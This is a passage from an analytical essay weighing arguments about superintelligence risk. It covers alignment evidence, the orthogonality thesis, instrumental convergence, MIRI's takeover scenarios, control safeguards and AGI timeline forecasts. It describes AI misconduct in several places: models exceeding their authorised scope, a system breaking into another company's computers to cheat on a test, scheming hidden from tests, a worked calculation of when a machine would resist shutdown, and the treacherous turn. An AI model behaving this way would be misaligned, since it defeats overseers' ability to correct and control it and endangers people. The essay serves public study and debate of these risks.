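Outside checks on the alignment claims are limited. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release, but studied its effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises Anthropic's candour about that earlier model but argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods warrant. It doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

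OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, saying that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security must stay ahead of the risks. The following month, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

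These decisions partly support Harris's fourth premise. Companies with strong commercial reasons to release their models held them back because their methods weren't working well enough, and those models are far weaker than a superintelligence. But the companies also noticed the problems and stopped, as people would want a system of control to do.

The wider field is no more confident. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities, states that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI.

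### Do the results carry over to superintelligence?

Belrose and Pope made an early case for optimism in 2023. They pointed out that developers can inspect and alter everything in a neural network, and can run the same model through any number of invented situations, see what it does and reset it. They also argued that human values are simpler than most skills and appear throughout the text that models learn from, so a model should learn what people value well before it becomes dangerous.

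Much of the later evidence fits this reading. Training against a few kinds of deception reduced many others, and cheap automated research reduced every failure that Chen and colleagues tested it on. But reading a model's numbers is much less useful when nobody knows what most of them mean. OpenAI had complete access to its long-running model but still learned about the new failures only by using it.

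More recent optimism relies on a chain of models in which each generation helps to align the next, so that no method has to work across the whole distance from present systems to superintelligence. Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8 is a small example of one link. Sonnet scored only two points below Opus on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Opus was 16 points above the best Claude model of early 2025, so a chain of two-point links would need about eight for each further gain of that size. Each link would also have to catch whatever the previous one missed.

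Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about automating alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they worry that it could produce a convincing safety argument containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, and that developers would then go ahead in the false belief that they had succeeded. They set aside the danger that the AIs doing the research might sabotage it, and the case in which everyone can see that no solution has been found.

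They think this is likely because many alignment research tasks have no clear test of success. It is much easier to check whether a model repeats a user's mistake about the capital of Australia than whether a 200-page argument about the motives of an unfamiliar kind of mind omits something important. Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They chose failures with public benchmarks partly because people can check the results, and they say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

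The two sides therefore agree that developers can usually reduce a failure once they can measure it. They disagree about failures that nobody has thought to measure, and about whether a more capable model would hide a failure from the measurements. OpenAI points out that when scheming disappears from tests, the results cannot show whether the model has stopped scheming or only hides it better.

Comparing tests with later behaviour over several generations of models could help tell the readings apart. Before each release, a developer could publish the rate of serious misbehaviour it expects in real use, and then record what happens. If it predicted one case in 100,000 tasks and found one in 90,000, and its predictions stayed about this accurate as models improved, that would favour the optimists. If the real rate were twice the prediction for one generation, ten times for the next and fifty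 times for the one after, the pessimists would be right that testing was falling behind. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports the pessimists, but it is a single case. Chen and colleagues suggest a related test, in which a forecasting model uses what people knew about one generation to predict the failures of the next.

Researchers could also hide a goal in a model and ask a team that doesn't know the goal to find it, using only weaker AI systems for help. Because the researchers know the goal, they would know if the team failed to find it. If such teams kept succeeding as models got stronger, supervision would be keeping pace, at least for the kinds of goals people know how to plant.

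Success in these tests would be weaker evidence than failure. A model planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would also behave well at first, so a good record is only somewhat more likely if the optimists are right. Suppose the chance of ten generations without a serious surprise is 95 per cent if the optimists are right and 50 per cent if the pessimists are. Someone who starts out undecided should then be about 66 per cent confident in the optimistic reading after ten good generations, but only about 9 per cent confident after a serious surprise.

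## Would an uncontrolled superintelligence be dangerous?

If people lost control of a superintelligence, it might ignore them or even help them. Harris's fifth premise is that a small difference between its goals and human goals could be disastrous, and he supports it mainly by comparing people to ants.

Harris chose ants for his analogy because nobody hates them. The ants under a building site die because the builders want the site, are far stronger than the ants and don't care enough about them to build elsewhere. For a superintelligence to kill people in the same way, it would have to want something they need, be able to take it, and care too little about them to leave it alone.

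Taken literally, the comparison of people to ants doesn't suggest extinction. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person, and people have never come close to wiping them out. Species that live in a single forest have done much worse, because one large project can destroy everything they need. People live almost everywhere, so a machine would have to work on a planetary scale to threaten all of them.

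### Can a machine be clever and have terrible goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. A chess program searches for winning moves, but if someone reverses its scoring, the same search will look for the quickest way to lose. A chemist can likewise use the same knowledge to make a medicine or a poison.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. But it does mean we can't assume that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be good. Even if there are moral truths that a superintelligence could discover, as some philosophers believe, it would also have to care about them, since a person can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it.

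The programmer Maciej Cegłowski rejects the thesis in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives. The standard example of a machine with a simple goal is one that turns the whole universe into paper clips, but Cegłowski thinks it would be more likely to write poems about paper clips. He adds that the smartest person he ever met, a former roommate, did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*.

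The roommate illustrates orthogonality because he combined great intelligence with very modest goals. He is evidence against the idea that every intelligent being wants to conquer the galaxy. But complex motives needn't include any concern for people, and a machine that valued both poetry and paper clips might still seek iron for the paper clips even if that harmed people.

### Why harmless goals could lead to conflict

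Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals are easier to achieve if a machine has more resources and keeps running, so machines with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has reason to avoid being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

Suppose a machine cares only about curing a disease. It has an 80 per cent chance of success if it keeps running, and people have a 10 per cent chance of finding the cure if they switch it off and carry on without it. If it tries to prevent the shutdown and fails, people destroy its research and nobody finds a cure. With a chance *s* of resisting successfully, it does better to resist when

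0.8*s* > 0.1

or when *s* is above 12.5 per cent. Below that level it does better to cooperate, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's treacherous turn.

This result depends on the machine caring only about the cure. Suppose it also considers defying people to be as bad as the cure is good. Resistance is then worth at most 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is less than the 0.1 it gets by accepting the shutdown, so it never resists. Instrumental convergence would do no harm if developers could reliably give a machine this aversion.

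The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many idealised settings, most possible goals favour keeping options open. For example, if one choice leads to shutdown and another leaves nine other outcomes available, a machine that is equally likely to prefer any of the ten will avoid shutdown nine times out of ten. But developers don't pick goals at random, so this isn't an estimate of how often real machines would resist shutdown.

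### MIRI's version of the argument

MIRI argues that superintelligent machines would pursue their goals persistently, because long tasks require it. A machine building a bridge will face bad weather and late deliveries, and it will be useless if it gives up at the first setback. MIRI compares such a machine to the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but keeps trying to win. People who wanted to stop the machine or change its goal would be another obstacle to it.

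MIRI also expects a superintelligence to have the wrong goals. A machine trained until its behaviour scores well may end up pursuing something that only correlated with high scores during training. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they developed a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutritious food until people invented junk food.

A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill people in several ways. Its projects might use up the air, water and sunlight that people need to live. It might kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. Or its factories might multiply so fast that their waste and heat make the planet uninhabitable within months. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively soon.

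That figure is a judgement, not a calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, whose testimony supports MIRI's side, has mentioned 10 per cent over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another.

The argument that long tasks require persistence is strong. There is less reason to think that a machine whose goal differs from what its developers intended would give people no weight at all. A machine that could capture all the Sun's energy would lose less than one part in two billion by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so even a slight concern for people, left by training, might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a man with $170 billion doesn't give $77, about the same fraction, to just anyone who asks. He is right that being able to spare something easily doesn't guarantee giving it. But many rich people do give away small fractions of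 their wealth, and nobody knows whether a trained machine would be more like them or more like a paper clip maximiser.

MIRI also considers the hope that a superintelligence would keep people as trading partners. The economist David Ricardo showed that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade with someone who is worse. But that gain doesn't protect the weaker side when the stronger one would gain more by overpowering it. When cars replaced horses, people didn't keep all the horses for the work they could still do. People kept the remaining horses largely out of affection, so this argument also depends on whether the superintelligence would care about people.

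A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's paper objected that its argument relies heavily on very rapid progress. The commenter thought it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely if people had three years to work with machines of nearly human ability before they became clearly superintelligent. MIRI could still be right about the eventual danger, but people would have more chances to notice and correct wrong goals in the machines.

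### Why would it want to dominate?

Pinker thinks that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. Natural selection is competitive, and it gave humans a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources along with their intelligence, but a machine that people design has no such history. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence.

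They are probably right, but Bostrom and MIRI don't disagree. Pinker's statement that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is very close to the orthogonality thesis. The best reply to him is instrumental convergence, because a machine that doesn't value power for its own sake could still seek it to achieve another goal, just as someone who takes no pleasure in money still needs it to pay the rent.

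LeCun answered this reply in a public exchange with Russell in 2019, arguing that designers would build in safeguards against harming people and add new ones whenever a machine behaved badly. He thought only a ridiculously stupid designer would give a superintelligent machine a single goal and no safeguards.

This is a good answer if designers can choose a machine's goals and keep correcting them. MIRI doubts they can do either. It says training shapes behaviour without reliably producing the intended goal, and that a capable machine would have a reason to resist correction. LeCun's optimism is more plausible for a machine that people improve in small steps, because they could test each safeguard before anyone's life depended on it.

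Harris doubts that we will avoid conflict because machines will be extensions of human beings, attached directly to our brains, as some people expect. He argues that building a superintelligence on its own is probably easier than completing the neuroscience needed to join one to a human mind. Companies that believe they are in a race will probably do the easier thing first.

### Would it misunderstand what people want?

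In many stories about dangerous AI, a machine takes its instructions too literally. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* gives the example of asking a superintelligence to end all human suffering, which it might do by killing everyone painlessly. In a 2019 article for *The New York Times*, Melanie Mitchell objected that such stories implausibly assume a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense.

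Pinker calls the stories self-refuting because they depend on people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also depend on a machine that can rewire human brains but can't work out what someone meant. He says that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

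Language models have made this objection stronger. A model asked how to get rid of mice in a kitchen won't recommend burning down the house, and a superintelligence would presumably understand ordinary requests at least as well.

But an employee can know exactly what the boss wants and still do something else. Pinker himself distinguishes intelligence from motivation, and if the two are separate, a machine can interpret an instruction perfectly without having the goal of carrying it out. His own distinction therefore answers much of his second objection.

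MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting the machine to have the chosen goal at all. The machine that kills everyone to end suffering is a failure of outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they couldn't cause this kind of disaster even by choosing a bad goal, because the machine wouldn't adopt it. Mitchell and Pinker have a good case against the story of the foolish genie, but MIRI is more worried about a machine that understands what people want and isn't interested in doing it.

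Pinker also relies on testing, and he notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks. Engineers achieved much of this by studying accidents, which helps only if people survive to learn from them. MIRI adds that tests could miss a treacherous turn, just as watching a candidate for dictator play a board game, when he knows he is being watched, would not show whether he would abuse power.

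### Is intelligence the same as power?

Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking's intelligence would have been little help in getting an unwilling cat into a carrier. A machine on a server would have a similar problem, because it would have to persuade others to do things for it. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been using strength rather than intelligence. Cegłowski also cites Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s, when soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the birds because they scattered.

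These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee success in a particular contest. Over a longer period, though, people largely decide where pet cats live and whether they breed. Australians later killed tens of thousands of emus for bounties. Emus are still numerous mainly because nobody has tried very hard to get rid of them.

Cegłowski shares Chollet's view that individuals owe much of their ability to civilisation. He says that Intel's best designers would need centuries to make microchips again if they were stranded on a desert island. Pinker similarly describes an AI without human cooperation as "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to make its processors and keep the electricity on.

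However, an AI with internet access isn't cut off from the world like a person on a desert island, and companies give their systems this access because it makes them more useful. MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. It accepts that waiting for experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan as carefully as designers of space probes, who use cheap simulations to avoid expensive tests.

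In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can limit an AI system's power to change the world around it even as its capability grows. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and won't trust a system with major jobs until it has worked well in minor ones. They recommend familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access.

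The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits and that control without alignment is enough. The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest. In a joint article later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the project that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if deployed soon.

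Narayanan and Kapoor are right that access matters as well as intelligence, but nearly everyone has to be cautious about granting access. If 1,000 organisations each had a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous system too much access, and their decisions were independent, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

### Limiting access instead of intelligence

A preprint by Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, turns the distinction between intelligence and power into a mathematical model. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that people should mainly restrict what AI systems can do and know. He sums up an agent's competence as

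IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and allowed to take. The three terms stand for making discoveries and acting on them, following known recipes, and using power directly. All three contain C, so an agent that can't act has no effect however clever it is. A dictator with little intelligence or knowledge can still do enormous harm.

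For a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes or weeks, Luuk argues, it is enough that all of the following are true.

1. Someone creates a superintelligent agent.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs or can get it quickly.
3. It can quickly use that knowledge to gain control of something capable of causing a catastrophe.
4. Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause one.
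5. It quickly misuses them.

He mainly attacks the idea that it could get new knowledge quickly, because physical experiments take time. In his model, an agent looks for discoveries by testing hypotheses. It chooses the best one available with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, each choice succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)*r*

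Luuk uses β = 0.9 for a superintelligence and β = 0.1 for a regular agent. The formula gives the following results.

| Share of hypotheses that lead to progress | Superintelligence succeeds | Regular agent succeeds | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | 90% | 10% | 9 times |

The advantage is large only when most hypotheses are useless, and it never exceeds the ratio of the two values of β. Luuk simulated six scenarios and ran each one 100 times at every level of intelligence. The superintelligence finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the regular agent. When each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

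He also added chokepoints, actions that take much longer because someone has to authorise them. In the digital scenario, these cut the superintelligence's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow a superintelligence disproportionately, but this is true only in relative terms. If one agent takes 10 days and another takes 90, a 30-day approval for each makes the totals 40 and 120. The first agent's advantage falls from ninefold to threefold, but each agent is delayed by the same 30 days and the first still finishes 80 days ahead.

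The ceiling of nine is also less informative than it looks, because Luuk chose the values of β that produce it, and nobody knows what value would describe human scientists. Intelligence in the model affects only which hypothesis the agent tests, so a more intelligent agent can't invent a faster test, although MIRI expects a superintelligence to do so. The simulations illustrate how waiting limits progress, but they can't show how fast a real superintelligence would be.

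Luuk acknowledges that this is not an empirical model of deployed AI. It leaves out competitive races, the reuse of earlier results and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. He accepts that progress towards a catastrophe could be fast in purely digital domains, where tests take almost no time. His safeguards also can't stop a system that bypasses them before anyone responds. He concedes that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and exploit, restricting control would be futile and only alignment would help.

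His practical advice is sensible for weaker systems too. He wants AI to give advice by default and to need separate human approval for critical actions, given through physical keys or other hardware that software can't operate. His case against limiting intelligence is less convincing, because lower intelligence delayed the agents in all six of his scenarios. He replies that if progress is slow enough for people to limit intelligence, it is also slow enough for the other safeguards to work. At most, this shows that people could use several useful safeguards together.

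### The exchange in *Persuasion*

In a June 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence. He calls superintelligence the ultimate version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of hiring someone whose aims differ from one's own. He argues that even if a scientist solved this problem, nothing would stop another company or country from building a superintelligence without using the solution.

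Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI depends on so much industrial infrastructure. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the largest data centres are visible in satellite images. He warns that this may not last, since better algorithms and chips could let much smaller groups build such systems.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, replied the following month in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that computers have no goals apart from the ones people give them, and that a superintelligence would just wait for instructions. He opposes a ban, but wants government standards and independent experts who can test and approve powerful systems.

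Kaplan cites as evidence the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face during a test that July. OpenAI had disabled the system's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced attacks. Kaplan notes that once free, the system finished its task and reported the results rather than pursuing a life of its own.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to wake up and rebel, but it doesn't do much to answer the argument from instrumental convergence. By Kaplan's account, the system entered another company's computers because that would help it cheat on the test. It didn't need an independent goal to do something its makers hadn't wanted. Kaplan says that a system that departs from its makers' intentions has a bug. MIRI could accept that description, since it fears such a bug in a superintelligence.

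Kaplan makes a stronger point when he asks what exactly Miotti would ban. No test separates a superintelligence from a very good AI system, and a data centre that looks suspicious in satellite images could be streaming films. Governments could use the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute, as the European Union does when it applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. But as algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually cover much harmless work.

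He also argues that the best protection against malevolent AI is benevolent AI, which could, for example, develop a vaccine against an artificial virus. That could help, but a virus can spread around the world in weeks, whereas people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?* lists among its common questions whether many AI systems with different goals would hold one another in check. They might if defence were about as easy as attack, but if none of the systems cared about people, the balance might not benefit us.

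Miotti and Kaplan may differ less in practice than in the argument about goals. A regulator with the authority to approve powerful systems could also refuse them, and if no developer could show that its superintelligence was safe, the result would be much like Miotti's ban.

### Other reasons for concern

Harris fears extreme inequality and war between rival states even if people keep control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could design machines to do any physical work, powered by sunlight, for little more than the cost of the raw materials. Unless people immediately used this wealth for everyone's benefit, he says, a few could become trillionaires while everyone else was left to starve.

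*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominance doctrine, in which rivalry between states is central. It holds that the first country or company to build a superintelligence could easily disarm all its rivals and then keep its lead indefinitely. The doctrine assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence, so progress on the control problem might make this danger worse. The paper contrasts it with the extinction doctrine, which holds that nobody stays in control.

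A small group could also use AI to seize power within a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to fire on a crowd or falsify an election. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 that AI systems loyal to a few people could remove this protection.

Pinker doubts that technology has much to do with political freedom. Governments persecuted dissenters when people wrote with quills, and the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest. Rich democracies could have put a camera in every bar and bedroom, but their citizens wouldn't have accepted it. This is good evidence about past technology, but all the governments in his examples depended on large numbers of people to enforce their orders, and a government with obedient machines might not.

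People could also lose power without anyone seizing it or any machine disobeying an order. Amadori and colleagues include in the extinction doctrine a scenario in which AI systems gradually replace people throughout the economy, politics and society. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in detail in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), where they argue that states and markets serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs.

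People who aren't needed for work can still have power. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their votes count because judges, officials and soldiers uphold the result, and machines might take over those jobs too.

Other writers think worrying about superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Cegłowski recalls that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb checked whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. He compares people who worry about superintelligence to physicists so absorbed in that question that they forget they are making nuclear weapons. His own concerns are mass surveillance, people using AI to exploit others, and carelessness that builds immoral behaviour into automated systems. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport objects less to AI progress than to the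 eccentric way a few companies pursue it.

These are good reasons to work on present harms, but they don't show that the larger danger isn't real. The physicists were right to check whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they could because they understood the reactions well enough to calculate the answer. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

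## How soon, and whether timing matters

Many people who accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous still think it is too far off to worry about. Harris says this is the most common reassurance from AI researchers, who usually put superintelligence 50 or 100 years away, and he calls it "a total non sequitur". He argues that superintelligence will come eventually if machines keep improving, and that nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building it safely.

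Harris also thinks 50 years is less time than it sounds. It is 600 months, and more than 120 have passed since he gave the talk. He borrows an analogy from Stuart Russell, who imagined a message from an alien civilisation: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." Harris thinks people would feel more urgency about the aliens than they do about AI.

Control depends on whether researchers find a method before superintelligence arrives, so a date for superintelligence can't settle the question by itself. The date still matters, because researchers are more likely to find a method in 500 years than in five. Likewise, a message from aliens saying they would arrive in the year 7000 would rightly cause less alarm than one saying they would arrive soon. Harris's reply is effective against the view that a distant danger is no danger, but less so against the view that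 people can deal with it later.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Harris quotes an unnamed researcher who compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison comes from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, Ng agreed that a crowded and polluted Mars might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't think it was productive to work on it yet. He thought the same about preventing AI from turning evil.

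This is a better argument than Harris's brief quotation suggests, because it is about what people can usefully do now. An engineer in 1850 who worried about mid-air collisions could have done very little, because nobody yet knew what an aeroplane would be like. Similarly, many of the methods that developers now test depend on features of language models that nobody could have studied in 2015.

But some early work turned out to be useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and companies later trained chatbots in much the same way. Russell also objected to the comparison itself, writing in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better one would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

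Ng told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He argued that human-level AI needed very different algorithms, and cited machine translation as evidence. Translation systems had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Machines still need far more text than a child does, but their translations have improved so much that the example is now much weaker evidence.

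By February 2026, Ng expected AGI to take decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. His two estimates are for different things, so they don't show exactly how much his view has changed. But a wait of decades could easily be shorter than the 50 years in Russell's message from the aliens.

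### What the experts said in 2016

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a survey in *MIT Technology Review* to show that experts weren't worried about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers had written on his behalf that March to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for long records of important work. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty replied.

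| Answer | Dates this covers | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | Up to March 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | March 2026 to March 2041 | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | After March 2041 | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | – | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, who was one of the 54, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked this in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

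Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close, and that people don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They also gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who said in September 1933 that extracting energy from atoms was "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

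Dafoe and Russell were right about the missing question, since someone can expect superintelligence in 2060 and still fear it. Some of their other points are weaker. Only 29 of Bostrom's 100 researchers replied, and those who worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. They joked that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but expecting something isn't the same as thinking that nothing could prevent it. The story about Rutherford shows that a great expert can be far too pessimistic about a technology, but AI also has examples of the opposite mistake, such as Herbert Simon's prediction in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

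Etzioni apologised for quoting a respondent who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that people should assess the risk with data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the rest.

All 80 respondents correctly predicted that superintelligence would not arrive by March 2026, so there is little evidence yet about whose forecasts were better. Only six of them chose the period that has just begun, but several prominent forecasters now expect superintelligence early in that period.

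### Forecasts in 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and so comes close to superintelligence. They all think the AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the broader system a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

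METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed was the biggest single reason for Lifland and colleagues' forecast. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They kept only the runs of their existing computer model, which simulates many possible futures, that matched this figure. In half of those runs, the superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

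The weakness of this method is that in August even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The few runs that match may therefore do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. With other companies' models included, progress was only 1.4 times as fast, which would reduce AI's contribution to about 1.3. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

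The group has revised its forecasts before. At the start of 2026 it put superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates for automated programming about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters ought to respond to new evidence, but these revisions show how far a date can move when one or two uncertain measurements change.

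In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. But unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. Its definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The typical expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with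 a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it won't happen this century. Multiplying by 0.8 to include it gives rough overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and some members may since have changed their minds. AI had also nearly reached one of the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR credited a Claude model with 3.1 hours on 8 May that year.

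Several well-known sceptics also expect a longer wait. Yann LeCun called AGI overhyped and still years away, as reported in Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed "AI 2027" as fiction, according to HotNews.ro. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that AGI was at least a decade away. These views are closer to the others than they sound, because "years away" could mean 2030, and a decade from Karpathy's interview is 2035, well before the panel's median.

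Recent experience doesn't clearly favour either side. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had underestimated it. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions and had graded five by September. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five prominent predictions aren't a fair sample, but the failures were mostly about what AI would do in the world, whereas panels often forecast test scores.

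That difference may explain why good short-term forecasters disagree about the long term. Epoch AI reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. It gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Someone like him can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close machines are to doing everything people do.

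### What a delay would change

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these dates affect the argument. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in 5, 15 or 40 years, with chances of 30, 40 and 30 per cent respectively. Suppose also that people will find a method of control in 10 years, in 30 years or never, with the same respective chances, and that the two dates are independent.

If superintelligence arrives in 5 years, it always comes before the method. If it arrives in 15, it comes first unless people find the method in 10, which leaves a 70 per cent chance. If it arrives in 40, it comes first only if there is no method. The overall chance that superintelligence comes first is therefore

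0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.67

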